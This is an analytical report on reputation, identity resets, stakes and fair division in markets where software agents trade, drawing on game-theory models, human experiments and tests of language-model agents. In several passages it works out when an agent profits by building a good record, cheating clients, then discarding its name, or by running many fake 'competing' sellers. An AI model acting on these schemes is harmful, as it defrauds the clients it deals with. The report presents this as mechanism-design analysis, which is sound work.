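When new identities are neither free nor expensive, a market has some choice about how to treat newcomers. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, derive a condition that limits this choice. In their model, community members ask each other for services. A service costs the provider c and is worth b to the client. Each member has a score, which rises by one when a client reports that the member followed the community's rule and drops to zero when a client reports a breach. Newcomers start with a score of K, and any member can pay w to leave and return as a newcomer.

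Let V(x) be the total that a member with score x can expect to earn from now on, K a newcomer's score, and w the price of a new name. The rule is whitewash-proof if V(K) − V(x) ≤ w for every score x, so that no member can expect to gain more by starting again than the price of a new name. If names are free, a newcomer's prospects can be no better than those of the worst-off member, which is a general form of paying dues.

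A high enough price for a new identity makes every rule whitewash-proof, so a market's designers can then be as generous to newcomers as they like. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar prove that a price of (b + c)/(1 − β(1 − α)(1 − ε)) is sufficient, where β measures patience, α is the turnover of members and ε is the share of wrong reports. With their illustrative values (b = 10, c = 1, β = 0.8, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2), this comes to about 26, more than two and a half times the value of a single service. A lower price may be enough for a particular rule.

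They also computed the best starting score for newcomers when scores ranged from 0 to 3. A starting score of 3 produced the most welfare, but resisted whitewashing only when services were cheap to provide. For more costly services, the best starting score fell to 0. Charging more for new names allowed a higher starting score.

Designers of actual scores face the same compromise. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) simulated a ranking of researchers' accounts. A naive version handled missing data badly and put an inactive newcomer at the 89th percentile, ahead of an established strong researcher at the 75th. After corrections, the newcomer started at the 27th percentile, but 23% of honest accounts would still have ranked higher under a new name. Starting newcomers at the median would tempt about half of honest account holders to change names. Starting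 them below the 27th percentile would tempt fewer, but it would also lower the rank of every honest newcomer.

### What an unfair division costs a player that can start again

These models concern helping and cooperation, but their logic also applies to dividing money. The following calculation is original to this report. It uses the dictator game of Zhang and colleagues, in which recipients may refuse dictators with bad reputations, and assumes that everyone else is fair to partners with good reputations and unfair to those with bad ones.

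When the sum to be divided is 1, a trusted dictator gains an extra 0.5 by keeping everything instead of splitting it equally. If it then discards its name, it has to buy a new one and accept whatever penalty newcomers face. Keeping everything is no longer profitable once the price of the name and the newcomer penalty add up to 0.5.

Suppose players treat newcomers as having a bad reputation. Dictators give them nothing, recipients refuse them with probability p, and making one fair division gives them a good reputation. Every player takes one turn in each role per round, so an established fair player earns 1 per round. An honest newcomer needs an average of 1/(1 − p) rounds to find a recipient who accepts it, and earns only 0.5 in that time, from its first fair division. On average, it therefore earns 1/(1 − p) − 0.5 less than an established fair player over the same period.

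| Chance of refusal, p | Average rounds until cleared | Newcomer's loss | Loss if always the dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

At p = 0, the loss equals the gain from one unfair division, the same tie as with permanent names. With any refusal, resetting an identity loses money even if the new name is free. The penalty is three times what deterrence requires at p = 0.5 and nineteen times at p = 0.9, and honest newcomers bear all of it. A price of 0.5 per name would deter equally well without any mistreatment, but it would bring back the problem of rich and poor players.

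Refusal is also a wasteful way to penalise newcomers. When a dictator short-changes a newcomer, the dictator keeps the money and nothing is lost overall, but when a recipient refuses an honest newcomer, both lose 0.5. At p = 0.9, recipients refuse an honest newcomer nine times on average before one accepts. Each of them would have done better to accept, so it's not obvious that self-interested recipients would keep refusing so often.

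The last column of the table is for a firm that only sells. The firm's loss is 0.5p/(1 − p), which reaches 0.5 only when p reaches 0.5. Buyers would therefore have to refuse new sellers at least half the time if names are free.

Buyers must refuse newcomers far more often when news of cheating spreads slowly. The calculation assumes that others learn of the cheating after one unfair division, but the seller of stale prices reached two hundred buyers before it dropped its name. If each deal is worth 1 and cheating gains 0.5 on each, the seller gains 100. To offset that gain, buyers would have to refuse new sellers 99.5% of the time, and an honest newcomer would need about 200 attempts to make its first sale. Refusing newcomers doesn't deter an agent that is about to stop trading for good, because it won't need another name.

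### Reputation as something to cash in

In the models above, a player with a good reputation gets better treatment but doesn't handle more business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies agents whose reputation attracts customers, and its results are less reassuring.

An agent's reputation in this model has two parts, both between 0 and 1. The level is how good its ratings are, and the maturity is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume v, the amount of business clients entrust to the agent. In the numerical work, v = √(level × maturity). An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.9 has a volume of 0.9, while one with the same level but a maturity of 0.1 has a volume of 0.3.

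In each period, the agent either works honestly or takes the money. Honest work earns a fee f per unit of volume, minus the cost of doing the work well. Taking the money yields a share θ of the volume, after which the agent pays a reset cost k and starts again with almost no reputation. The market may also require a stake equal to a share s of the volume, which the agent loses if it takes the money. An honest agent gets its stake back, but tying up the money costs it an amount a per unit staked, for example in lost interest.

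Looking at a single period, cheating earns more than honest work whenever

(θ − f − s(1 − a)) × v > k.

This condition leaves out the cost of good work, and including it would make cheating more attractive. Gatta and colleagues' baseline has θ = 0.7, f = 0.06 and k = 0.05. Without a stake, the condition becomes 0.64v > 0.05, so cheating earns more than working at any volume above about 0.08. An agent with a volume of 0.5 would make 0.30 by cheating and at most 0.03 by working.

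A moderate stake changes little. With s = 0.3 and a = 0.03, the same agent makes 0.15 by cheating and about 0.026 by working, and cheating still earns more at any volume above about 0.14. Honest work earns more at every volume only once the stake reaches about 61% of everything the agent handles. If the stake were the only deterrent, it would have to be nearly as large as the sum at risk.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

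The one-period comparison leaves out the future business that an agent loses by cheating. The full model includes all future earnings and multiplies those t periods away by δ^t, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is closer to 1 for agents whose clients come often. In this model, a better reputation makes honest work more valuable, because the agent has more future business to lose, but it also increases the sum that the agent can take today by cheating.

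When each new rating changes a reputation only slightly, an honest agent earns about fv in every period, which is worth fv/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets θv once, plus the small value of starting over. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − δ) and shrinks if θ is smaller.

With the baseline values and δ = 0.9, honest work is worth 0.6v, where v is the agent's volume. If a new identity starts with a level and maturity of 0.01, cheating is worth about 0.7v − 0.045. Cheating is therefore the better choice above a volume of about 0.45. At a volume of 0.3, honest work is worth 0.18 and cheating 0.165, while at 0.8, honest work is worth 0.48 and cheating 0.515. An agent could behave well until it has built a good reputation, then cheat once that reputation attracts enough money. Clients would have learned very little about the next deal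 from its long clean record, even though the record was accurate.

More patience reverses the result. At δ = 0.95, honest work is worth 1.2v and is the better choice at every volume, but this depends on the reset cost. If new names are free, cheating becomes better for agents with a volume below about 0.27, while larger agents stay honest. This is partly because reputations hardly grow in this simplified case, so a small agent can expect little future gain. At δ = 0.9, cheating is better at every volume if new names are free.

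These figures come from the simplified formula. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically, they found that the formula was almost exact when reputations moved very slowly and less accurate the faster they moved. At higher speeds, temptation can rise with reputation in one range and fall in another. The parameter values are illustrative, and the researchers left it to later work to fit the model to data from real agent markets.

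In the model, an agent that can cheat and keep its old name and part of its record has even less to lose than one that must start again. A single zero would lower the average score of the seller with 340 good ratings by only about 0.3%. A market that averages ratings therefore deters theft less than one that erases a proven thief's record.

An agent in this model is honest if it does the work for the agreed fee, even if that fee is high. Higher fees make agents more honest because they give agents more future income to protect. With δ = 0.9, raising the fee from 6% to 7% of volume is enough to make honesty the better choice at every volume. Honest dealing can therefore conflict with equal division, since clients may have to leave an agent more than half of the gain to keep it honest.

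How serious the problem is depends on what the agent handles. The seller of shipping prices saves only its two-cent cost by sending stale data, and risks losing a four-cent profit on each future sale. Concern for its reputation should deter it fairly easily if other buyers find out. An agent that holds clients' money and earns a small percentage could steal much more relative to what it earns.

### What stakes can do

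Stakes and reputation work much better together than either does alone. In the case with δ = 0.9, a stake of about 8% of volume makes honesty more profitable than cheating at every volume, compared with the 61% needed when only the current period counts. The stake can be smaller because it has to cover only the part of the gain from cheating that exceeds the value of the future business a cheater would lose.

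Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents put less effort into quality as the required stake rises, because tied-up money makes the business less profitable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can tempt agents with a lot of business more strongly to cheat. In the simplified case, though, it never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as honest work stays profitable. Paying interest on the stake reduces both problems.

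Gatta and colleagues assume that a cheat always loses its stake, but Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, allows for imperfect detection. The paper models networks in which independent providers supply services such as storage or wireless coverage, and each provider passes or fails an audit. To deter cheating, the lost stake plus the value of the lost reputation must be at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by how much cheating raises the chance of failing.

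For example, suppose cheating saves a provider 1, honest providers fail 5% of the time and cheats fail 25% of the time. The ratio is 1/(0.25 − 0.05), so the total penalty has to be at least 5. If the network audits half the time, the penalty has to be at least 10. If cheats are no more likely to fail than honest providers, no stake will work, because the penalty falls equally on both. Qazi considers cheating hardest to police in networks that check AI computation by sampling its output, since a cheap substitute's output can be difficult to tell from the genuine output.

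Providers in this model can also escape a bad record by returning under a new name. To prevent this, the price of a new name, the loss of the stake and the income forgone while the old stake is locked must together exceed the benefit of escaping probation. Qazi notes that stakes and lock-up periods cannot always achieve this, and that raising them is likely to keep out honest newcomers. The condition also assumes that new names start in good standing. A network could put newcomers on probation instead, but that would reintroduce dues for them.

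This is hard to apply to AI agents for two reasons. First, Qazi assumes that each piece of hardware can have only one identity, which a network can enforce for a wireless hotspot, but software has no such natural limit. Second, a seller loses its stake only for a breach, so one that delivers accurate data passes any audit and keeps its stake even if it takes most of the gain.

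## Experiments with people on refusal, bargaining power and new identities

In the dictator-game model, the modeller sets how often recipients refuse. In laboratory experiments, people decide for themselves, and refusing a stingy partner usually means giving up a little money. These experiments show how often people refuse anyway and how much more their partners then give.

### Seeing a dictator's record

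*Generosity motivated by acceptance* (Zisis, Di Guida and colleagues, 2015) reports such an experiment with 292 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each student was either a dictator or a recipient for all 30 rounds, with a new random partner every time. Dictators had 10 points to divide, worth about 33 euro cents, and had to give at least 1. The first three rounds were ordinary dictator games, which gave each dictator a record. From then on, recipients saw what their partner had given in the last three rounds played, and chose whether to play. If a recipient declined, both got nothing for that round.

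Some students played the ordinary game throughout, for comparison. In one variant of the new game, recipients also saw how often others had refused the dictator, and in another they had only a 50% chance of seeing the record.

| Version | Mean gift out of 10 | Most common gifts | Recipients who agreed to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictator game | 2.2 | 1 or 2 | No choice |
| Last three gifts shown | 4.2 | 4 or 5 | 83% |
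| Gifts and past refusals shown | 4.2 | 4 or 5 | 89% |
| Gifts shown half the time | 3.5 | 3 or 4 | No clear difference from 83% |

Showing the record nearly doubled the mean gift. In earlier dictator games, people gave about 28% of the sum on average. *Take it or leave it* (Nelissen et al., 2009) reports that ultimatum offers are usually close to half and that responders often reject offers below 30%. A visible record therefore brought gifts close to ultimatum offers, although recipients could not refuse the gift itself.

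Recipients refused about one meeting in six. Anyone who cared only about money would never have refused, since dictators had to give at least 1 point. Recipients averaged 2.2 points per round in the ordinary game and roughly 3.5 (0.83 × 4.2) when records were shown, while the dictators' average fell from 7.8 to about 4.8. Recipients therefore gained 1.3 points per round and dictators lost 3, and the difference of 1.7 was lost to refusals.

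A refused round left the dictator's record unchanged, so a student whose record showed three gifts of 1 could improve it only after somebody agreed to play, much like the shunned players in the models who can't regain a good reputation. Showing how often others had refused a dictator didn't lead to widespread refusal. Acceptance rose slightly, though with five sessions per version the rise could be due to chance.

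### Giving in order to be accepted

Zisis and colleagues conclude that dictators gave more because they wanted later recipients to accept them. The best evidence is that gifts fell to the level of the ordinary dictator game in the final round, when no later recipient would see them. Dictators also gave less when they knew their current partner hadn't seen their record, but still more than in the ordinary game, presumably because a later partner might see the gift in their record. Recipients who couldn't see a record agreed to play almost 95% of the time.

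The researchers put the same idea into a model. A dictator who gives p keeps 10 − p now and has a chance a(p) of keeping the same amount next round. The dictator's success is proportional to (10 − p)(1 + δ × a(p)), where δ is the weight on the next round. Suppose recipients always accept a dictator known for giving 5, but accept one known for giving 1 in only 30% of cases. If δ is 0, giving 1 scores 9 and giving 5 scores 5. If δ is 10, giving 1 scores 36 and giving 5 scores 55.

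The model matched the spread of gifts better with a large δ, but this is fairly weak support, because a version without δ had already matched the average gifts and an extra parameter usually improves the fit. Fernández Domingos, Burguillo and Lenaerts (2017), in *Reactive Versus Anticipative Decision Making in a Novel Gift-Giving Game*, add some support from simulated dictators that learn by playing. Against recipients with one fixed threshold, a learner that repeated whatever had earned rewards and a learner that planned ahead both found the best gift, but only the planner responded to changes in the game as people had.

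A record built for strategic reasons may predict later behavior poorly. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2019) put 240 students into groups of three. Person A divided 100 units with B, either as a dictator or as an ultimatum proposer. Person C then chose how much to entrust to A, the experimenters tripled that amount, and A chose how much to return. In half the groups, A knew beforehand that C would see B's rating of A.

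The prospect of a rating raised A's average gift from 43 to 53. The threat of rejection raised it less, from 45 to 52, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. When C saw ratings, former dictators returned 39% of what they received and former ultimatum proposers only 23%. Without ratings, both returned 33%. Each condition had only 20 groups, and assignment wasn't random, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, a buyer reading a seller's record should consider whether earlier customers could reject the terms.

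### Leaving for a dollar

Smith and Wilson (2017), in *Equilibrium Play in Voluntary Ultimatum Games*, also let people decline to play, but the offers they observed were much less equal. They started from Adam Smith's claim in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that "Beneficence is always free, it cannot be extorted by force". In an ordinary ultimatum game, the experimenter assigns the roles, and the proposer must make an offer under threat of a veto that neither player asked for. Smith and Wilson suspected that generous offers and angry rejections were partly a response to this compulsion.

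In their version, the responder moved first and could either end the game, giving each player $1, or continue. If the responder continued, the proposer chose between splitting $24 equally and keeping $22, leaving the responder $2. The responder could then accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Each pair played once.

Only 6% of the 48 responders took the dollar. Of the proposers who then got to choose, 40% offered $2, and responders accepted 61% of those offers, a high rate for an 8% share. Smith and Wilson cite an earlier experiment in which 31% of proposers offered a 20% share rather than an equal one, and responders rejected 44% of those offers. In another, responders rejected 80% of offers worth 10% of the sum.

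Offering $2 was therefore slightly more profitable than splitting the money equally. The proposer could expect 0.61 × $22, or about $13.40, instead of $12. In the experiment with the 20% offers, however, the unequal offer earned the proposer about 45% of the sum on average, while the equal offer earned 50%.

The evidence is limited, however. Judging from the percentages, about 18 proposers offered $2 and 11 responders accepted, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Smith and Wilson also had no group that played the same game without the exit, so they compared their results with other people's experiments, which used different sums and choices. And 60% of their proposers still offered an equal split.

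A second version produced far more unequal outcomes. The proposer could split $24 equally or choose an investment that doubled the total to $48, with $13 for the responder and $35 for the proposer. About 76% of proposers invested, and 94% of responders accepted. But the investment gave the responder a dollar more than the equal split did, so both players were better off. The result shows that people will accept a smaller share of a larger sum, but it is weak evidence about whether they would accept a greedy division of a fixed sum.

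### Reputation, exit and consent

The two experiments differ in several ways, and the most important is whether people's behavior could affect their later dealings. Nobody learned how Smith and Wilson's proposers had behaved, so a proposer who offered $2 lost no later deals. The dictators in Tilburg were in the same position in the final round, and they too stopped being generous. The experiments therefore roughly agree at the one point where they are alike in this respect.

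Gifts were higher in Tilburg even though leaving paid nothing there and a dollar in Smith and Wilson's game, so the payoff from leaving can't explain the difference. In both games, leaving paid less than the worst split on offer. The Tilburg recipients had information about the dictators, so they could refuse the stingy ones and accept the others, whereas Smith and Wilson's responders had to decide before they knew anything about the proposer.

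Timing weakened the exit further. Once a responder had agreed to play, they could no longer take the dollar, and rejecting the offer paid nothing. Even an exit worth $8 would have been useless by then. An agent that pays in advance for data it can't inspect is in a similar position.

Smith and Wilson argue that consent matters because people who choose to enter a game have less reason to resent its outcome, and proposers then feel less obliged to be generous. They cite an auction experiment in which losing bidders received take-it-or-leave-it offers for a second unit and rejected only 12 of 273. Shops and x402 payments work the same way, since the seller posts a price and only willing buyers enter the transaction.

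Consent may well make people more tolerant, but the Tilburg results limit how much it can explain. Those recipients also chose to play and knew something about their partners. If agreeing to play made greed acceptable, dictators should have given less than in the ordinary game. Instead, they gave nearly twice as much overall and about the same in the last round. Consent could still matter more to a responder deciding whether to veto an offer than to a dictator who faces no veto. A test would need the same people to play the game with and without the exit, and with and without a record.

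### How outside options set the split

In both experiments, people who walked away got little or nothing. In a market, someone who walks away usually looks for another partner, so the least they will accept from this one depends on what they expect the next partner to offer.

André and Baumard worked out when that floor is one half, and *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) explains and extends their result. Suppose a responder who rejects an offer will meet a new partner and is equally likely to be the proposer or the responder next time. The new pair will also divide a sum of 1, so each member can expect half on average. If having to search reduces the value of that prospect to δ/2, with δ between 0 and 1, the responder accepts any offer of at least δ/2, and the proposer has no reason to offer more than that. The offer is 0.45 when finding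 a new partner is easy (δ = 0.9) and 0.1 when it is hard (δ = 0.2).

This depends on everyone having the same chance of proposing. Debove and colleagues instead had strong players always propose to weak ones. Offers to the weak players still came close to half if changing partners was easy, even when only 5% of the population was weak.

A short calculation shows why. Let w be a weak player's average earnings per deal, and suppose half the population is weak. In half of its deals, a weak player faces another weak player and earns 0.5 on average. In the other half, it faces a strong player, who offers δw, just enough to keep the weak player from leaving. So w = 0.25 + 0.5δw. At δ = 0.9, w is about 0.45 and the strong player's offer is about 0.41. As δ approaches 1, both approach 0.5.

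Weak players do well here because they can deal with each other. A buyer of shipping prices can't do this, because other buyers have no price table to sell. If sellers always name the price, and a buyer must pay to search again to see the next one, the equation becomes w = δw, and the buyer ends up with nothing for any δ below 1. Each seller can charge slightly more than the others, because a buyer who leaves has to pay for another search, and all the sellers reason the same way.

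Experiments with people support the general point. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, a 2015 study by the same group, combined a behavioural experiment with simulations and a game-theoretic model. According to the summary published with its data, partner choice led to fairness only when people had equal outside options. When their options were unequal, people competing to be chosen became too generous or too selfish for an equal split.

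People also seem to consider their alternatives when deciding whether to leave a partner. *Social environment-based opportunity costs dictate when people leave social interactions* (2024) describes four studies in which participants received a share of a new pot every few seconds and could leave at any time to wait for another partner. The researchers varied how fair the current partner and the others in the group were, and, as the title indicates, the alternatives mattered. A seller with a record of fair division may therefore still lose buyers who know of fairer sellers, and a greedy seller may keep its buyers if the others are worse.

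Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) found in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* that free choice of partners can widen existing inequality. They gave 336 people unequal starting funds and made some more productive than others, which also made them more attractive partners. A new agent with little money is an unattractive partner for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

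### When one side has competitors

Sellers do much better if they can compare offers before choosing. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared two-person ultimatum bargaining with a market in which nine buyers bid for one seller's item. In all four cities, competition drove the market to its theoretical equilibrium, in which the seller gets nearly everything. Two-person bargaining didn't reach equilibrium in any of them.

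Bidders offer the seller almost everything because a slightly better offer wins the whole deal. If two bidders each offer half of a sum of 1, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 0.25. Either could offer 0.51 instead, win for certain and keep 0.49. The same reasoning applies at 0.6 and at 0.9, so offers rise until almost nothing is left for the bidders. A bidder who dislikes unequal outcomes has little reason to hold back, because another bidder will get the deal and the outcome will be just as unequal.

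One extra competitor is enough to produce much of this effect. In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) added one competitor to a two-person ultimatum game, which greatly changed the offers people accepted. They found that pure self-interest couldn't explain the changes and that an adequate explanation needs both concern for fairness and mistakes. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) notes that competitive laboratory markets usually reach equilibrium within a few periods, even when one side takes the whole income.

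Easy entry on one side of a market can therefore change how the gain is divided, even without misconduct. The table of shipping prices is worth ten cents to the buyer and costs two cents to supply. If ten independent sellers can each serve every buyer, and buyers see all their prices, the price should fall towards two cents and buyers should collect nearly all of the eight-cent gain. If thousands of buying agents instead compete for something scarce, such as the last hour of computing time before a deadline, the seller should collect nearly all of the gain. Refusing partners with bad reputations doesn't change the split in either market if everyone there has a good record.

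New names do not necessarily add competitors, though. If one operator runs all ten sellers, it can keep every price at nine cents while buyers believe they are comparing rivals.

Distrust of newcomers deters identity resets in theory, but it also limits competition and so raises what an established seller can charge. Suppose new sellers offer the table at their cost of two cents, but buyers think there is a chance r that a newcomer's data is worthless. A newcomer's offer is then worth 10(1 − r) − 2 cents to the buyer, and a fully trusted seller can match it at a price of 2 + 10r cents. The trusted seller can charge three cents at r = 0.1 and six cents, the equal split, at r = 0.4. At r = 0.8 it can charge ten cents and keep the whole gain.

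People may not regard such outcomes as fair. The partner-choice theory implies that judgments of fairness should follow supply and demand, but DeScioli (2013) objects that people often consider prices in competitive markets unfair. *Delegating Responsibility to the Market* cites survey evidence that supports this objection, but also cites economists who regard competition as a fair procedure because it measures each side's contribution relatively objectively. If fairness means an equal split, a price of two cents is as unfair as a price of ten.

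### Shedding a name

Dictators in the Tilburg experiment could not hide what they had given before. *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems* (Wibral, 2015) compared a laboratory market where sellers kept their ratings with one where they could erase their rating profile and start again as new sellers. In the market that allowed erasure, buyers trusted sellers significantly less, and sellers were significantly less trustworthy.

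Friedman and Resnick's theory of cheap pseudonyms would predict this pattern. The experiment studied trust and honest dealing, so it does not show how erasable names would affect the way honest traders divide a gain.

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured how much a new name costs a seller in a real market. An established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots, some under his usual name and some under new names created for the study. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price. Because the same honest dealer sold every lot, the discount on the new names was purely a penalty for being new.

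That penalty is small compared with what a seller could gain by taking payment for a lot and sending nothing, which is at most the price of the lot. A seller who then started again under a new name would lose 8.1% per sale, so the discount would take about twelve sales to cancel the gain. If the new name earned a good record sooner than that, cheating and starting again would be profitable, unless eBay, the payment company or the police stepped in. Trade on eBay in those years evidently depended on more than buyers' distrust of new names.

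A smaller part of the study compared new sellers who had one or two negative ratings to new sellers who had none, and found that the ratings had no effect on what buyers would pay. Buyers apparently saw all new sellers as risky and didn't distinguish much among them. In such a market, a seller with a short, bad record gains nothing by switching to a new name.

### From students to software

The experiments that support refusal most strongly gave each person one name and no way to get another. Students in Tilburg, for example, could not return as several different dictators or copy a generous classmate's record. Wibral allowed resets, but neither Wibral nor Zisis and colleagues let participants run many identities at once, which is the easiest trick for someone who runs software agents.

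AI agents may not share people's reasons for refusing either. The Tilburg recipients gave up money to avoid stingy dictators, and their willingness to do so helped make generosity profitable. If a principal tells a buying agent to get the most from each purchase, the agent may accept any seller who leaves it a cent. Another principal might have its agent reject every seller with even one complaint. Neither agent would behave like the students, who agreed to play 83% of the time.

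Intentions matter to people as well. In *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015), one player chose which die to roll, and the roll determined how fair the split was. Of 31 people who could switch to a new partner afterwards, 24 took account of which die the partner had chosen, and only eight took account of the result. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* (Raihani and Barclay, 2016) found that people preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one. A buying agent that sees only prices and delivery scores can't judge a partner's intentions, and it would prefer the poor but fair partner only if its principal or its training led it to value fairness for its own sake.

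Differences between recipients also led dictators in Tilburg to give more. The dictators didn't know how much the next recipient would demand, and a gift of 5 was safe with every recipient. If thousands of buying agents run on the same model with the same instructions, they may all accept the same minimum. A seller would then have to discover that minimum only once, and would have no reason to offer more.

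Of all these results, the effect of competition probably depends least on who is playing. Roth and colleagues found that bargaining differed between countries, but market outcomes did not differ in ways that affected payoffs. To outbid a rival, bidders only need to prefer a deal to no deal and be able to compare bids, and software can do both. Even students in four cities differed in how often they refused poor offers, so the refusal rate for software agents has to come from experiments on those agents.

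## Experiments with language-model agents in simple games

In the models of refusal, players favour partners with good records, avoid partners with bad ones, and don't think worse of a player for turning away a cheat. When players can easily take new names, strangers must also do worse than partners with good records. Researchers have tested language-model agents on each of these points, though rarely together and mostly in games about cooperation. Many of the language models they used are a generation or two old.

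### Agents that can drop a partner

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system in which agents judge each other and decide whom to meet again. After each encounter, an agent writes short verdicts on its partner and itself, each with a score from −1 to 1, then keeps the partner as a contact or drops it. An agent that is pleased or displeased with a partner can also gossip to another agent, which may then drop that partner too.

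Each run had 20 agents, some with prosocial preferences and others with selfish ones. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from mid-2024. They played three games:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each. A lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing.
- In an energy-saving programme, taking part helped everyone but inconvenienced the participant.
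- In an investment game, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds, and an investor accepted or refused. Accepted investments doubled, and the trustee then kept to the agreement or broke it.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

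The percentages are cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs. Gossip added little, probably because 20 agents who keep meeting learn most of what they need from experience. Gossip should matter more to a buyer who rarely meets the same seller twice. But about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it might be a poor way to spread warnings.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from refusal. Removing reputations took away the agents' verdicts on their partners and themselves, so they had no basis for dropping anyone. No version kept the verdicts but made agents stay with their partners. Writing a verdict on itself may also remind an agent to behave well, and a profit-minded principal could leave that step out.

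The 98% in the investment game measures honesty, so a trustee who proposed to keep nearly all the proceeds, found a willing investor and then paid the small share they had agreed on would count as a success.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that gossip also works among self-interested agents, including in a simulated transaction market. The agents identified and excluded persistent defectors, and filtered out false gossip by comparing several reports with their own experience. The paper also reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperated more in line with their incentives, whereas chat models often cooperated even when it didn't benefit them.

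### Reputation compared with repeated play

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models and got much weaker results from reputation. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B, all from the second half of 2025, as well as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They told each model to maximise its own points.

The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who either shares the returns or keeps them. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. When the models played once with no further arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

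Tewolde and colleagues then added one arrangement at a time. Under repetition, the same players played each other repeatedly. Under reputation, each player met random new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version of reputation also showed the histories of the partners' earlier partners. The remaining arrangements let players delegate their move to a mediator, or sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions.

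The table rescales the average payoffs in each game, so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
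| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation worked best in the trust game, which is the closest of the four games to paying a seller for data that the buyer can't inspect. It had almost no effect in the traveller's dilemma.

Tewolde and colleagues suggest that reputation did so much worse than repetition because free-riding is easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and because a few uncooperative players can make outcomes worse for everyone. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions and hardly ever appealed to reciprocity. They may also handle long histories badly, since reputation tended to work better when they saw fewer past rounds.

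The design probably contributed too, because nobody could refuse a partner. Players could penalise a known defector only by defecting, which went on their own records. Under the shorter history, later partners couldn't check whether the victim had deserved it, which is the flaw in image scoring. The fuller history should have helped, and Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players can sustain cooperation if they see enough of it, but the models cooperated less with it. Records that agents can read may therefore be more useful than complete records, but the experiment provides little evidence about markets where a buyer can walk away.

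Tewolde and colleagues also couldn't include reputation in a simulation that favoured the other arrangements, in which users switched to whichever models earned most. Under repetition, this switching raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99. Nobody knows whether the score under reputation would have risen as well.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues found in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) that more recent models do respond to a partner's reputation. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models cooperated 61.9% of the time when the instructions described the partner as cooperative and 41.5% when they described it as competitive. The partner's actual play mattered much more. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time against a generous script and 17.7% against an exploitative one. In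 a one-off purchase, however, the buyer has no earlier rounds to judge from and can only use the seller's reputation.

### When a blank record is worth having

In CoopEval's reputation setting, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

If agents behaved like this in a market, almost all of them would want a new name. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that other agents cooperate with 60% of agents using a new name, 45% of those that have just cooperated under their current name, and 10% of those that have just defected under it.

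| Conduct | Earnings per round, same name | Earnings per round, new name each time |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Always defects | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Each new name would be worth up to 1 to a defector. Even an honest agent would gain 0.3 by discarding its good record, whereas the theory of cheap pseudonyms requires that it lose by doing so.

There is good reason to doubt that the pattern would carry over, because all the players in CoopEval started together and played every round, so a partner without a history existed only in round one. The models may have started out more trusting and become warier as defections accumulated. In that case, a new name in round ten would get no extra trust for being new. To test this, researchers would have to introduce new names partway through.

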